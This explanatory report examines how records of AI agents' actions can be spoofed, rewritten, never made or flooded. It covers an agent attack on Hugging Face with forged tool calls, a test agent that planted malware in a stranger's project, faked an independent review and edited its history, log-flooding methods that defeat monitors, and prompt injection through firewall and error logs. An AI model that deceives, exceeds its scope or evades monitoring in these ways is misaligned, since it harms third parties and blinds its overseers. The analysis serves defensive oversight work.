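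Errors or dishonesty by Sol are a bigger risk for findings that something was rare, such as attempts to deceive people. If Sol reports that an agent forged an output, a person can check the transcript at that point, but checking a report that Sol found nothing means rereading the transcripts. A model from another developer could have reread a sample to test whether Sol was biased towards models like itself, although it might have had the same difficulty with background programs.

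### What would survive a falsified transcript

Hugging Face has the best independent evidence. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion through its own security telemetry, then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker events. It announced the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.

Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered the actions from logs on a code sandbox that the agents had used, and compared them with its own platform's records. It decoded most of the encrypted material with GLM-5.2, which is not an OpenAI model. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* peak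 at 7,677 actions on 11 July, when the message board was also busiest.

The two reconstructions are not fully independent, because Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the attack from the timelines of Hugging Face and OpenAI. The sandbox logs came from a machine on which the agents could run anything. OpenAI also reports that agents gained administrator-level access to one of Hugging Face's computing clusters, so the platform's records were not fully protected from them either. Still, forging a transcript at OpenAI would not have changed any of these logs. Outsiders can also examine more of Hugging Face's evidence than OpenAI's. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that Hugging Face's report prints code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's is almost all text.

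OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate its key findings. OpenAI's account agrees with Wijk and colleagues' on the main events but not on every number. Both describe an agent that found exposed Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and posted them on the board. Wijk and colleagues mention two working credentials, while OpenAI counts 14.

The table sorts the main conclusions by how much they depend on the transcripts.

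| Conclusion | Evidence outside the transcripts | If transcripts were falsified |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke into Hugging Face, mostly on 11 July | Hugging Face's platform logs | It would stand |
| Agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files | The copy of the board | It would stand, unless agents had also altered the board |
| Agents developed and shared ways to spoof tool calls | Announcements, packages and replies on the board | It would stand, since false output is what the finding predicts |
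| About 700 agents joined the attack | Heavy traffic about the attack on the board | Wide participation would stand, but the number comes from Sol's search of the transcripts |
| Agents mainly wanted to trick the scorer | Open discussion of the scorer on the board | It would probably stand, because spoofing did not change the recorded reasoning |
| No agent tried to alert a person | OpenAI learned of the activity from its own monitoring | It would be weak, because a failed attempt might appear nowhere else |
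| Spoofing stayed small and crude | No known announcement of anything larger | It would be weak, because skilled spoofing is the kind a search would miss |

The board is only a limited second source, because agents wrote it and their posts could be mistaken or dishonest. It is still useful because a different machine stored it, so an agent would have had to falsify both records consistently to mislead investigators.

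### The weeks on either side

An earlier board had existed on the same package server. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the server with a fresh copy, and it told Wijk and colleagues that this had erased all the messages. OpenAI's report adds that the company preserved the old server's storage, so the messages may still exist. The investigators saw one transcript from before the replacement, and they rely on OpenAI's assurance that the period up to 6 July contained no other critical steps.

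The days after 13 July are a more serious gap, because what happened then could have affected the earlier evidence. By the end of 13 July, agents had obtained administrator credentials for the new package server, and the investigators are not sure how they used them. OpenAI said in a conference talk that by 19 July agents had administrator permissions on the cluster that ran the package server. OpenAI copied the board from a server the next day, and by then the agents may have been able to change that server's contents.

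Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages on the board, but saw none succeed in the transcripts they had. They consider it unlikely that the board was materially altered, partly because agents had little reason to alter it, but they could not check this for the later break-in at OpenAI because they had no transcripts from it. They also cannot rule out that agents used their wider access after 13 July to edit transcripts. Hugging Face's logs would not reveal such edits, because they cover what the agents did on Hugging Face's systems, not how OpenAI recorded it.

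## Records rewritten or never made: a UK government test and Microsoft 365 Copilot

On 28 July 2026, about two weeks after the main break-in at Hugging Face, monitoring at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff soon found that an agent had been trying to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. When someone publicly called the code malware, the agent changed its earlier posts, which it could do without breaking into a log store because the posts were its own.

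### The test and the attack

The exercise compared an existing cyber range with a new one, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* of 4 August. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent tries to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. The Institute ran seven models on the two ranges for a total of 122 runs, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. It also switched off the filters against hacking, as OpenAI had done in its own tests.

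Agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. The Institute counts 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by Sol in a single run. Most were part of one continuous effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so the total is weak evidence of how often agents behave this way.

The agents went out of bounds partly because of their instructions. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a company blog post based on the Institute's technical report, explains that the prompt listed which networks were in and out of scope but did not explicitly forbid manipulating people. In several runs, an error also marked the intended way into the range as out of scope. These problems cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

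The main run lasted more than 30 hours. The agent could not find a way into the range, so it searched GitHub, a code-hosting site, for words from the exercise. It found an unrelated project whose name contained one of them and concluded that the project was part of the test. It then opened a pull request, a proposed code change for the project's maintainer to review, and hid malicious code in what looked like a bug fix.

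### Rewriting the public record

A diagram in the technical report, whose text Willison (2026) reproduces, shows what happened next. Another user warned that the pull request contained malware. The agent replied that nothing in it downloaded or ran anything. The agent then used a second account to claim that it had reviewed the code and found no malware, and replied from the first account to thank the second for the "independent verification". A summary of the agent's reasoning shows that it planned to wait a few minutes before posting the second comment so that the two would not look coordinated.

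The agent also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, and UK AISI reports that the agent considered continuing under a new identity. According to Chaos Labs, the agent made the edit by rewriting part of the pull request's history and claiming that the malicious code was an accidental leftover from development. In a message styled as an automated notice, the agent had also told whichever AI agent read it next that the pull request had been approved and was waiting to be merged.

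A pull request consists largely of material its author wrote, including the code, a description, and commit messages, which are short notes on what each change does. On most code-hosting platforms, the author can replace all of it. Someone who opened the page after the edit would have found a plausible bug fix, an explanation and an apparently independent review. The main evidence against them was the stranger's warning, which the agent could not control.

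The maintainer refused the change. DHInsights' *An AI agent faked identities and doctored its own history* (2026) adds that the agent stopped only when it reached its token limit, and that the pull request stayed open until the developer closed it. The maintainer's caution kept the code out, since no technical barrier would have stopped the maintainer from accepting it.

The edits could mislead only people who relied on GitHub. The Institute had its own transcript of the run, which recorded the agent creating the posts and later changing them. None of the agents attacked the Institute's systems, so there is no particular reason to doubt this transcript, unlike the OpenAI transcripts, which contained spoofed tool calls.

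The transcript was accurate, but nobody was reading it while the agent worked. The Institute's security team noticed the agent's Tor traffic through general monitoring. The agent was using Tor to get round network restrictions on GitHub, and might not have set off the alarm if it had told the same lies over an ordinary connection. After the alert, staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, found the pull request, and stopped every run within an hour. They then reviewed all 122 runs, a total of 212,840 messages, with automated screening followed by manual analysis. The Institute also began scanning about 40,000 earlier runs for similar behaviour.

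In a separate run, a Mythos 5 agent published an access token, a kind of password, for its GitHub account. Agents in other runs, including one running on Sol, found the token and took over the account. Because the agents shared a token, GitHub's data alone could not show which of them had used the account. The Institute could tell them apart because it had a transcript of each run.

The Mythos 5 agent lied to the maintainer and to other GitHub users, but it is not a clear case of scheming. The Institute explains that the agent was pursuing its assigned task, and there is no report that it tried to hide its actions from the Institute.

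### What the agent wrote about its targets

The agent's reasoning is also a record that the agent writes. In this incident, the reasoning described the maintainer as a simulated "persona" who was part of the exercise. An investigator who accepts this description would conclude that the agent made an honest mistake.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested that explanation for the Institute. They used compaction, a feature of long runs. When a run becomes too long for the model to take in at once, the model summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. The summaries of this run described real people with words such as "persona" and "sim", so the agent based its next steps on an error in its own notes.

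The researchers replaced these words with neutral ones and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue from the edited summary, with simulated tool outputs so that nobody could be harmed. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Even with all 16, the agent continued the attack every time. When they added a further section that explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

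Yet Mythos 5 could often judge the situation correctly when asked. After about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it did argue that the maintainer was simulated, its reasons were often bad. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it cited in 90% of its answers a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, which is just as likely if the maintainer is human. The researchers identified 15 types of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that let the agent continue, a pattern they call motivated reasoning.

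Anthropic's analysis of separate incidents in its own tests supports the same conclusion. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that separate instances of Mythos 5, shown the tool outputs from an incident out of context, judged 79% of them to come from real systems. The same model could apparently recognize the evidence when it had no task to finish.

An investigator can therefore trust that the agent wrote "this person is simulated" without accepting that what the agent had seen supported the claim. The same sentence can mislead an AI reviewer. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the company's incidents, because the agent's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Their study also relies heavily on the models' reasoning and answers, which they had no clear way to verify.

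### Whether later models still hide what they do

Anthropic had already reported concealment in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in a system card published in April 2026. A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and test results. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* covers the card's evidence that the model knowingly broke rules and tried to hide it. It also reports that tools for examining the model's internal activity showed that it suspected a test in about 29% of behavioural test transcripts without writing this in its scratchpad, where it reasons before it answers. Unwritten suspicion is different from hiding a change to a file, but it shows that a model's written reasoning can leave out something an evaluator would want to know.

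Tests before release may also miss the worst cases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the model's most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use inside Anthropic. The effectiveness of that monitoring is less certain than Anthropic first suggested. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company clarified that its adversarial tests had covered only one key component of the monitoring system.

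The closest evidence for later models comes from 100 simulated hacking challenges that Järviniemi and colleagues ran with eight models. Each run began with a summary of failed attempts, and another AI model simulated the environment. The researchers recorded how far each agent went, from investigating an outsider, to creating a fake identity, to influencing a human reviewer, to trying to deliver malicious code. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent tried to deliver malicious code.

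| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
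| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they also suspected far more often that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't tell whether the newer models behave better or just recognise tests better. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw practical obstacles, so it might attack where the obstacles are smaller. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, which may have cut some attacks short. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool outputs were fabricated, and it might act differently on the real internet.

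The stages in the table don't include covering up after a challenge, so the table doesn't show whether later models still hide what they have done. A model that rarely attacks will have few attacks to hide, but the low rates don't show how it would treat its own record if it did something wrong and someone noticed.

### A Copilot answer without an audit entry

The Copilot case involved no deceptive agent. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can open an organisation's files and answer questions about them. When it opens a file for an employee, the organisation's audit log should record the access. Microsoft tells customers that if auditing is enabled, the system logs Copilot interactions without extra configuration.

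On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, was trying to generate such log entries to test a product when he noticed that some did not appear. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes the discovery. Further tests showed that whether an entry appeared depended on the form of Copilot's answer, which a user could influence with an ordinary request. An employee about to leave for a competitor could have used this to read files through Copilot without the expected record.

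Accounts differ slightly on what was missing. Korman describes the log as empty. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that information was missing from the audit events for files in SharePoint Online, Microsoft's file storage for organisations. If so, the log might still have shown when an employee used Copilot, but not which file Copilot opened. That could help an investigator who already suspected the employee, but not one searching for everyone who had read a particular file.

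Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft at once. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's tracking page still showed that the company was trying to reproduce the flaw. On 2 August Microsoft told him that a full fix would follow on 17 August and that he could publish from 18 August. It rated the flaw "important" but declined to give it a CVE number, the public identifier security teams use to track known flaws, explaining that the fix would reach Copilot automatically and customers did not need to do anything. On 14 August it told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. Korman then disclosed the flaw himself, and Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures* reported the fix and Microsoft's decision not to inform customers.

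Microsoft's reason makes sense for future entries, but updating Copilot does not create the missing records of files it opened in the past. Customers still needed to stop treating the old log as complete. This matters most to organisations such as hospitals, which may have to account for access to patient data. The affected period may also have been long. After finding the problem, Korman learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed it a year earlier.

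Korman tells organisations that used Copilot that their logs are probably wrong. This is plausible for a large organisation that used Copilot heavily, because the flaw could occur by accident, as it did for him. But he gives no figure for how often it happened, and much of what is known about Microsoft's handling of his report of the flaw comes from him.

### Why a missing entry is harder to notice

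The agent wrote the record on GitHub itself. An investigator should not trust an agent's commit message, status report or review comment without checking it against something the agent did not write.

Microsoft's software, not Copilot's model, was supposed to write the audit entry, but whether it wrote a complete one depended on how Copilot answered. Because of this flaw, a missing entry was not good evidence that Copilot hadn't opened a file for an employee, though the flaw gave no reason to doubt the entries that did exist.

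Investigators often rely on absence to clear people. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a probability p that an employee used Copilot to read a leaked file. Let m be the probability that such a reading leaves no entry. If the log contains no entry, the probability that the employee read the file is

P(read | no entry) = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

If p is 30% and the log never misses a reading, m is 0 and the empty search clears the employee. If the log misses half of all readings, m is 0.5 and the probability falls only to about 18%. If the employee knew how to avoid an entry every time, m is 1 and the probability stays at 30%, so the search provides no evidence. The log was therefore least useful for investigating the people most determined to avoid it. A customer unaware of the flaw would have assumed m was close to 0 and cleared someone it should have kept investigating.

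An investigator can at least examine an altered entry. It may conflict with another record, as the agent's edited pull request conflicted with the stranger's warning, and a tamper-evident log can reveal the change if it was made after the entry was stored. If the software never made an entry, there is no gap in the numbering and nothing to compare with an earlier copy. The absence also looks normal, because most employees do not open most files on any given day.

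Someone can notice the omission only if they know from another source that the event took place. Korman knew because he had made the request himself. An organisation can repeat this test deliberately by having staff open chosen files through the assistant in various ordinary ways and checking that each access appears in the log. This would catch accidental gaps like the one he found, but it could easily miss one that appears only when a user words a request unusually. To check real events, the organisation needs a second record, such as the file store's own log of what it supplied.

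## Flooding a log so that evidence is lost or overlooked

A file store's own log can show which files Copilot opened, but only if the store kept the entry and somebody reads it. A flood of entries can prevent either. The forty thousand status checks in the earlier example only hid the record of the deletion, so investigators could still find it with a better search. A larger flood can exhaust the logging system's processing power or storage, and searching can't recover the entries lost as a result.

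### Outrunning the recorder

The kernel, the core of an operating system, records each request from a program, such as opening a file, in a small area of memory called a buffer. A separate program, the collector, empties the buffer and writes the log. All programs on a machine usually share one collector. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, studied what happens when one program, a "super producer", creates events faster than the collector can process them. An attacker can cause this without administrator rights, and heavy traffic to a complex website can be enough.

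The researchers first generated events at adjustable speeds on machines with 1 to 32 processor cores. They then set up a server with two separate web applications. Simulated visitors overloaded the recorder through one application, and the attacker broke into the other. They tried this 120 times with each recording tool and counted an attempt as successful only if the log contained nothing about the attacker's connection. They repeated the test with a limit on each application's processor time.

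| Recording tool | Events lost, 1 core | Events lost, 32 cores | Unrecorded break-ins, default settings | Unrecorded break-ins, processor limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux Audit | Nearly all | Nearly all | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Sysdig | 31–33% | 98.5–98.9% | 120 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| LTTng | None | About 60–72% | 107 of 120 | 107 of 120 |
| NoDrop, the researchers' own tool | None | None | 0 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

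Machines with more cores lost more because every core could produce events, while each of the three existing tools still had one collector thread. The processor limits hardly helped because the flooded application stayed within its limit while the shared collector did the work of recording its events.

A recorder can instead keep everything and take whatever resources it needs, but then an attacker can use it to slow down the whole machine. Jiang and colleagues built two such recorders. Even with processor limits in place, the application that was not flooded lost up to 56% of its performance with one recorder and up to 84% with the other.

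The researchers also explain why simpler remedies fail. A cap on each program's event rate is hard to set, because normal rates vary, and an attacker can split the flood among several programs. With the largest buffers the machines could support without crashing, Sysdig still lost 86 to 88% of events on 32 cores. A method for removing redundant events could process about 2,000 per second on each core, but a super producer easily creates 100,000 per second.

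NoDrop gives every thread (a strand of a running program) its own buffer. When the buffer is full, the thread has to stop and process its events, using its own share of processor time. A flood therefore slows down the program that causes it and cannot push out events from other programs. On average, applications ran 6.58% slower with NoDrop than on Linux without any recorder. Like Sysdig, NoDrop cuts off any value longer than 80 bytes, so it doesn't keep every event in full.

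It is also hard to deploy. Mao, Ujcich and Ma (2025), in *No Provenance Left Behind*, point out that it supports only an old version of the Linux kernel and can crash current ones. They propose changing the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which program runs next, so that programs producing many events wait while the collector catches up. In their most demanding test, Sysdig lost between 39% and 98% of events under three existing schedulers and none under theirs. However, with Sysdig, the two heaviest workloads took on average 49% longer under their scheduler than under Linux's default, which was faster partly because it let events be lost. Their scheduler relies on a trained neural network, and they acknowledge that they cannot guarantee a complete record.

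None of these experiments involved AI agents, but an agent with a command line has all the access a super producer needs. It could also cause losses by accident, since the most demanding test was many processes searching a large directory at once, which a coding agent might do for good reasons. Compiling a large program caused no loss under any scheduler. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) found that four other recording tools lost 90 to 100% of events in most of the ordinary benchmark workloads it tested. A gap in an operating-system log, like a gap in a transcript, is therefore weak evidence of tampering.

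### When the log is full

Even if the collector keeps up, the disk eventually fills. The operator must then stop the system, stop recording or overwrite old entries. According to Datadog's *Configure auditd max_log_file_action Upon Reaching Maximum Log Size*, Linux's audit service by default starts a new file and discards the oldest one. Tenable's *4.1.2.3 Ensure system is disabled when audit logs are full* argues for shutting down the machine where security matters most, because an undetected intrusion there is worse than an interruption, though few online shops would make that choice.

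The attack depends on what the system does when its log is full. If the system overwrites old entries, an attacker can act first and flood the log afterwards. At the shop from the earlier example, the deployer could delete the address table and then generate entries until the logging system overwrote the record of the deletion. The deployer would not need permission to edit or delete log entries, and the loss would look like normal expiry. If the system stops recording instead, the attacker can flood the log first and then act unrecorded. If the system shuts down, anyone who can generate enough entries can force the shop to close.

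Sending log entries to another machine as they arrive protects those already sent. But entries still waiting to be sent can be lost, and the receiving machine can also be flooded.

### Too many alarms to read

Stick, a program from 2001, was designed to overwhelm the people who read alarms from intrusion detectors. At the time, many organisations used detectors that compared network traffic with a list of known attack patterns. Stick set off false alarms by generating traffic that matched these patterns without attacking anything. Giovanni, who wrote Stick, explains in *Fun with Packets* that organisations hire just enough people to handle a normal number of alarms, and he questions whether anyone would find one real alarm among 60,000. In his test, Stick set off more than 450 alarms within two seconds.

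The flood could also disable the detector. Cortez (2001), the same author under another spelling, wrote in the mailing-list post *Re: Stick DOS* that one commercial product had switched itself off during testing. According to a report on the Information Security News mailing list, the product's maker, Internet Security Systems, developed two fixes, and the attacker's bandwidth limited the size of the flood. Giovanni wanted detectors to check whether an alarm was plausible, for instance whether the two computers had opened a connection. Such a check removes faked alarms, but it would not remove the status checks that an agent really performs to fill its log.

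### The odds of seeing a telling entry

Suppose a log contains 20 entries that would reveal what an agent did. A reviewer reads 500 entries chosen at random, so that every entry is equally likely to be picked. If there are N entries in total, the chance that the reviewer sees at least one of the 20 is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − 500/N)²⁰

| Entries the reviewer samples from | Chance of seeing at least one of the 20 |
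|---|---|
| 10,000 | 64% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 2,000, left after a search that keeps all 20 | 99.7% |
| 200,000, left after the same search because the flood imitates the telling entries | 5% |

With a million entries, the reviewer would have to read 50,000 of them to get back to 64%. The formula also assumes conditions that favour the reviewer. Even with 10,000 entries, the chance is only 5% if a single entry records the deletion, and about 5% if the 20 entries are adjacent and the reviewer reads one continuous block of 500. A reviewer who sees a telling entry may also fail to recognise it.

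Targeted search helps find evidence in a flooded log much more than faster reading does. The shop's investigators know that the address table is missing, so they can search for commands that mention it and perhaps read every result. A monitor watching for trouble in general has no specific term to search for. Flooding is therefore a bigger threat to routine monitoring than to an investigation of known harm, unless the attacker can guess the investigators' search terms and fill the log with matching entries.

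### Whether AI reviewers remove the problem

An AI reviewer can read far more than 500 entries, but it still has a limit. In *TRAIL* (2025), a benchmark for finding errors in agent traces, the longest traces were about twice as long as the models could take in. Both input limits and traces have grown since then. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) found that reviewers that read a whole trace at once still had to skip 22 to 29% of the traces from SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks. If an operator treats skipped traces as clean, a run that is too long for the reviewer is never checked.

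A model's accuracy usually falls well before its input reaches the context limit. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy at finding relevant information in irrelevant text fell from 98.1% to 69.7% as the input grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. GPT-4o is an old model, but leading models from early 2026 also miss dangerous actions more often when those actions come after a lot of harmless activity.

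AI monitors differ widely in how well they handle long logs. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on runs of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were nearly perfect on short runs were barely better than chance on long ones. Their short-run scores did not predict this drop, so an operator has to test its own monitor on records as long as the ones the monitor will read.

Some of the measured decline in accuracy on longer runs may occur because the question gets harder, rather than because the logs are read less well. *DeFA* (2026) presents a method for identifying the exact step at which a run went wrong. The method was right in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130 steps, where there are also more incorrect answers to choose from. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found no clear relationship between length and accuracy in one of its two datasets, using a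 small model. In the other, very long runs were particularly difficult.

Long records can also make a reviewer suspicious of harmless runs. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) padded records of an agent making bank transfers with harmless email and file searches, then asked seven Claude models to rate the records from 1 (harmless) to 5 (suspicious). On short records, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave higher ratings to runs that contained a violation. Beyond 50,000 tokens, the average difference between bad and harmless runs almost disappeared, largely because the ratings of harmless runs rose. If an attacker flooded the log, a reviewer like this would raise many false alarms, and people would have to sort through them as they did in 2001. The padding also changed the mix of actions in the records, so length may not be the only cause.

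Dividing the review into smaller tasks helps. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* judged each part of a trace separately and could evaluate every trace, with no loss of accuracy on the longer ones. But a reviewer who looks at one part at a time may miss misconduct spread over many, such as a forbidden payment split into three small ones. Yang and colleagues included this case. In their method, one model extracts the relevant facts from the whole record and another judges only those facts. For most types of violation, this restored a difference of more than 1.5 points on the longest records. However, the researchers wrote a separate extraction prompt for each type, so the method depends on knowing what to look for. The weakest model gained little on the harder types.

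*Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) argues for a reviewer that searches the log with tools, as a human investigator would. *Agent System Operations* (2026) proposes a statistical filter that uses little compute to select suspicious parts of the log for an AI reviewer. Both approaches reduce how much text the model has to read, but they bring back the selection step, so an attacker can try to mislead the search or the filter.

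Cost also limits review. In *AutoRAS* (2026), four AI monitors checked 100 runs on exam and mathematics questions for between $0.17 and $4.89 in total, and all four agreed with human annotators on about 95 to 97% of judgements. At these prices, an operator can afford to review every short run. Reading the OpenAI transcripts, by contrast, cost roughly $300 per transcript, including repeated searches. An agent can lengthen a record very cheaply by starting a simple program that generates entries, while the reviewer pays for every token it reads.

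Attackers could also try to use up the resources of the AI that reviews the logs. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC* lists "denial of analysis" among the things an attacker could gain by planting text in logs, but the abstract gives no figures. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) tests a defence against attacks that use up an agent's resources, but it does so on agents carrying out tasks rather than reading logs.

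No AI agent in the incidents described so far deliberately flooded its own log, and there seems to be no documented case elsewhere. The closest case is the package server at OpenAI, where agents left about 20 million entries. As far as anyone has established, those were a by-product of sending files and cheating on tests. The threat is inferred from attacks on older logging systems and from the measured weaknesses of AI reviewers.

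### Defences and their weaknesses

An operator can give each agent, account or machine its own quota of log space and processing, so that a flood uses up only the flooder's share. If the logger drops entries once a quota runs out, an agent can use up its own quota and then act unrecorded. To prevent this, NoDrop makes the program wait. Quotas also fail if the attacker has many identities, as with Stick, whose false alarms appeared to come from addresses all over the internet. At the shop, the coder and the deployer share a database key, so either could use up the quota for both.

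Operators can also reserve capacity for the most important events, such as deletions and changes to permissions. The recording tool eAudit gives priority to certain system calls and provides a separate buffer for each core. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* found that eAudit was the only complete recording system that was efficient and lost no events, although it does not build the graph of linked events that analysts use. Priorities cannot make up for a collector that gets too little processor time, and Mao and colleagues found that eAudit lost 15% of events under one alternative scheduler. The operator must also decide in advance which events matter, and an attacker may be able to flood the log with those.

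Aggregation replaces repeated entries with a single line and a count. The deployer's status checks would shrink to one line, with the deletion next to it. This defeats a crude flood, but an attacker can get around it by making every entry slightly different, so that each one looks rare. Giovanni designed Stick to vary its false alarms because simple filters could have removed a few fixed patterns. Aggregation may also hide a harmful action that resembles routine work by counting it with the routine entries.

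Statistical detectors have a similar weakness. *NLLog* (2026) describes a detector that scores a session by a weighted average of its entries, and acknowledges that padding the session with normal activity can hide an attack. Calculating the weights from a period known to be clean protects them from later manipulation but does not prevent padding.

A high volume of log entries can itself trigger an alert. Forty thousand status checks in an hour should stand out at a small shop, but on a busy system legitimate work causes similar peaks, and staff may learn to ignore the alert. An attacker can also increase the volume slowly. Giovanni describes detectors that gradually learn to treat repeated false alarms as normal, which can let a real attack go unnoticed. The alert must also reach staff by a route that the flood cannot block.

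Investigators cannot determine from a volume alert how much evidence is missing. The kernel telemetry study estimated losses by generating a known number of events and counting how many reached the log. An operator could do the same continuously with harmless test entries. If the operator sends 1,000 during a flood and 600 reach the log, the system is probably losing about 40% of entries, provided that it treats all entries alike. In the earlier calculation for missing entries, m would then be about 0.4, and an empty search would lower a 30% suspicion only to about 15%. The suspicion would fall even less if the attacker had waited until the flood was at its worst.

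## Commercial AI assistants made to obey text stored in logs

If an AI agent reads a log and can also change the systems it covers, an attacker may be able to harm those systems by adding a single entry to the log, without hiding anything in it. Researchers from the security start-up Tenet Security demonstrated this attack, called GhostJacking, on 9 August 2026 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes attacks on agents that work with three commercial services: Cloudflare, which filters traffic to websites; Datadog, which collects telemetry; and Sentry, which collects error reports from software. In all three attacks, the service stored the attacker's text accurately, and an agent later acted on it.

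### A blocked request takes over a domain

In the Cloudflare demonstration, the attacker sends a company's website a request that Cloudflare's firewall recognises as malicious. The firewall blocks the request and logs it. The log entry includes the text that a browser normally sends to identify itself. The attacker has replaced this text with what looks like a security scanner's finding about the company's DNS records, the public entries that tell browsers and mail servers where to find a domain.

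The attack continues only when an analyst asks an AI agent to review the blocked requests. The demonstration used Cursor, a coding agent, which reached Cloudflare through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give agents access to outside services. One connection let Cursor read logs, and another let it change settings. Cursor read the planted finding, altered one DNS record and added another, which let the attacker redirect the company's web traffic and email. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* adds that the agent then reports the issue as resolved. Tenet says the attack also worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

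The researchers called their talk "Your WAF Blocked Us, That Was The Exploit" (a WAF is a web application firewall). The firewall protected the website's software by blocking the request, but it didn't protect the agent, which later read the same text in the logs. A web server can't act on a recommendation to change DNS records, but an agent with permission to make the change can, and this can harm the company.

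Being blocked probably helped the attacker. A busy website receives far more requests than anyone reviews, so text in an ordinary request might have expired before anyone read it. But analysts ask about blocked requests, so the attacker did not need to flood the log or guess what a reviewer would search for.

The agent's changes looked legitimate because it made them with access the company had given it. An investigator could still have good evidence, since the attack did not require altering the firewall log, the agent's transcript or Cloudflare's record of the DNS change. Only the agent's report that it had solved the problem would be false. Linking the other records is harder if the agent worked under an employee's account. In IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), the security adviser Jeff Brown calls this "attribution collapse" and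 warns that a regulated company may lack the evidence to assess how serious the change was.

### Public keys and an endorsement from another AI

Websites that use Datadog or Sentry often contain a key that lets visitors' browsers send error reports, and anyone who inspects the page can find it. Tenet collected more than 2,700 Datadog keys and nearly 2,400 Sentry keys from web pages and other public sources. Sentry documents its key as safe to publish because it lets the holder send reports but not read them, though some writers call these keys leaked. Sentry's reasoning was reasonable when only people read the reports, because a stranger with the key could do little more than waste their time. It is much weaker when an agent with a command line reads them, because a stranger could use a report to get the agent to run commands.

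In the Datadog demonstration, the attacker used such a key to submit a fake error made to look like an urgent diagnostic alert. When an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors, it read the alert and ran the attacker's program, which sent out cloud credentials and other secrets.

In the Sentry demonstration, Sentry's own agent, Seer, read a fake report that contained a supposed fix and presented the fix as its own conclusion. As with the shop's planner, the attacker's text then reached a second AI system, Cursor, as advice from another agent, and Cursor ran the attacker's code.

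A simpler version, which Tenet calls Agentjacking, needs only one agent. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (9 June 2026) explains that Sentry accepts reports from anyone with the key, and that its MCP server passes them to agents as trusted output. The researchers formatted their fake report to look exactly like Sentry's advice on fixing errors. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports that the attack succeeded 85% of the time across the most popular coding agents, and that agents ran the attacker's code even when prompted to ignore untrusted data.

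### What Tenet tested on real companies

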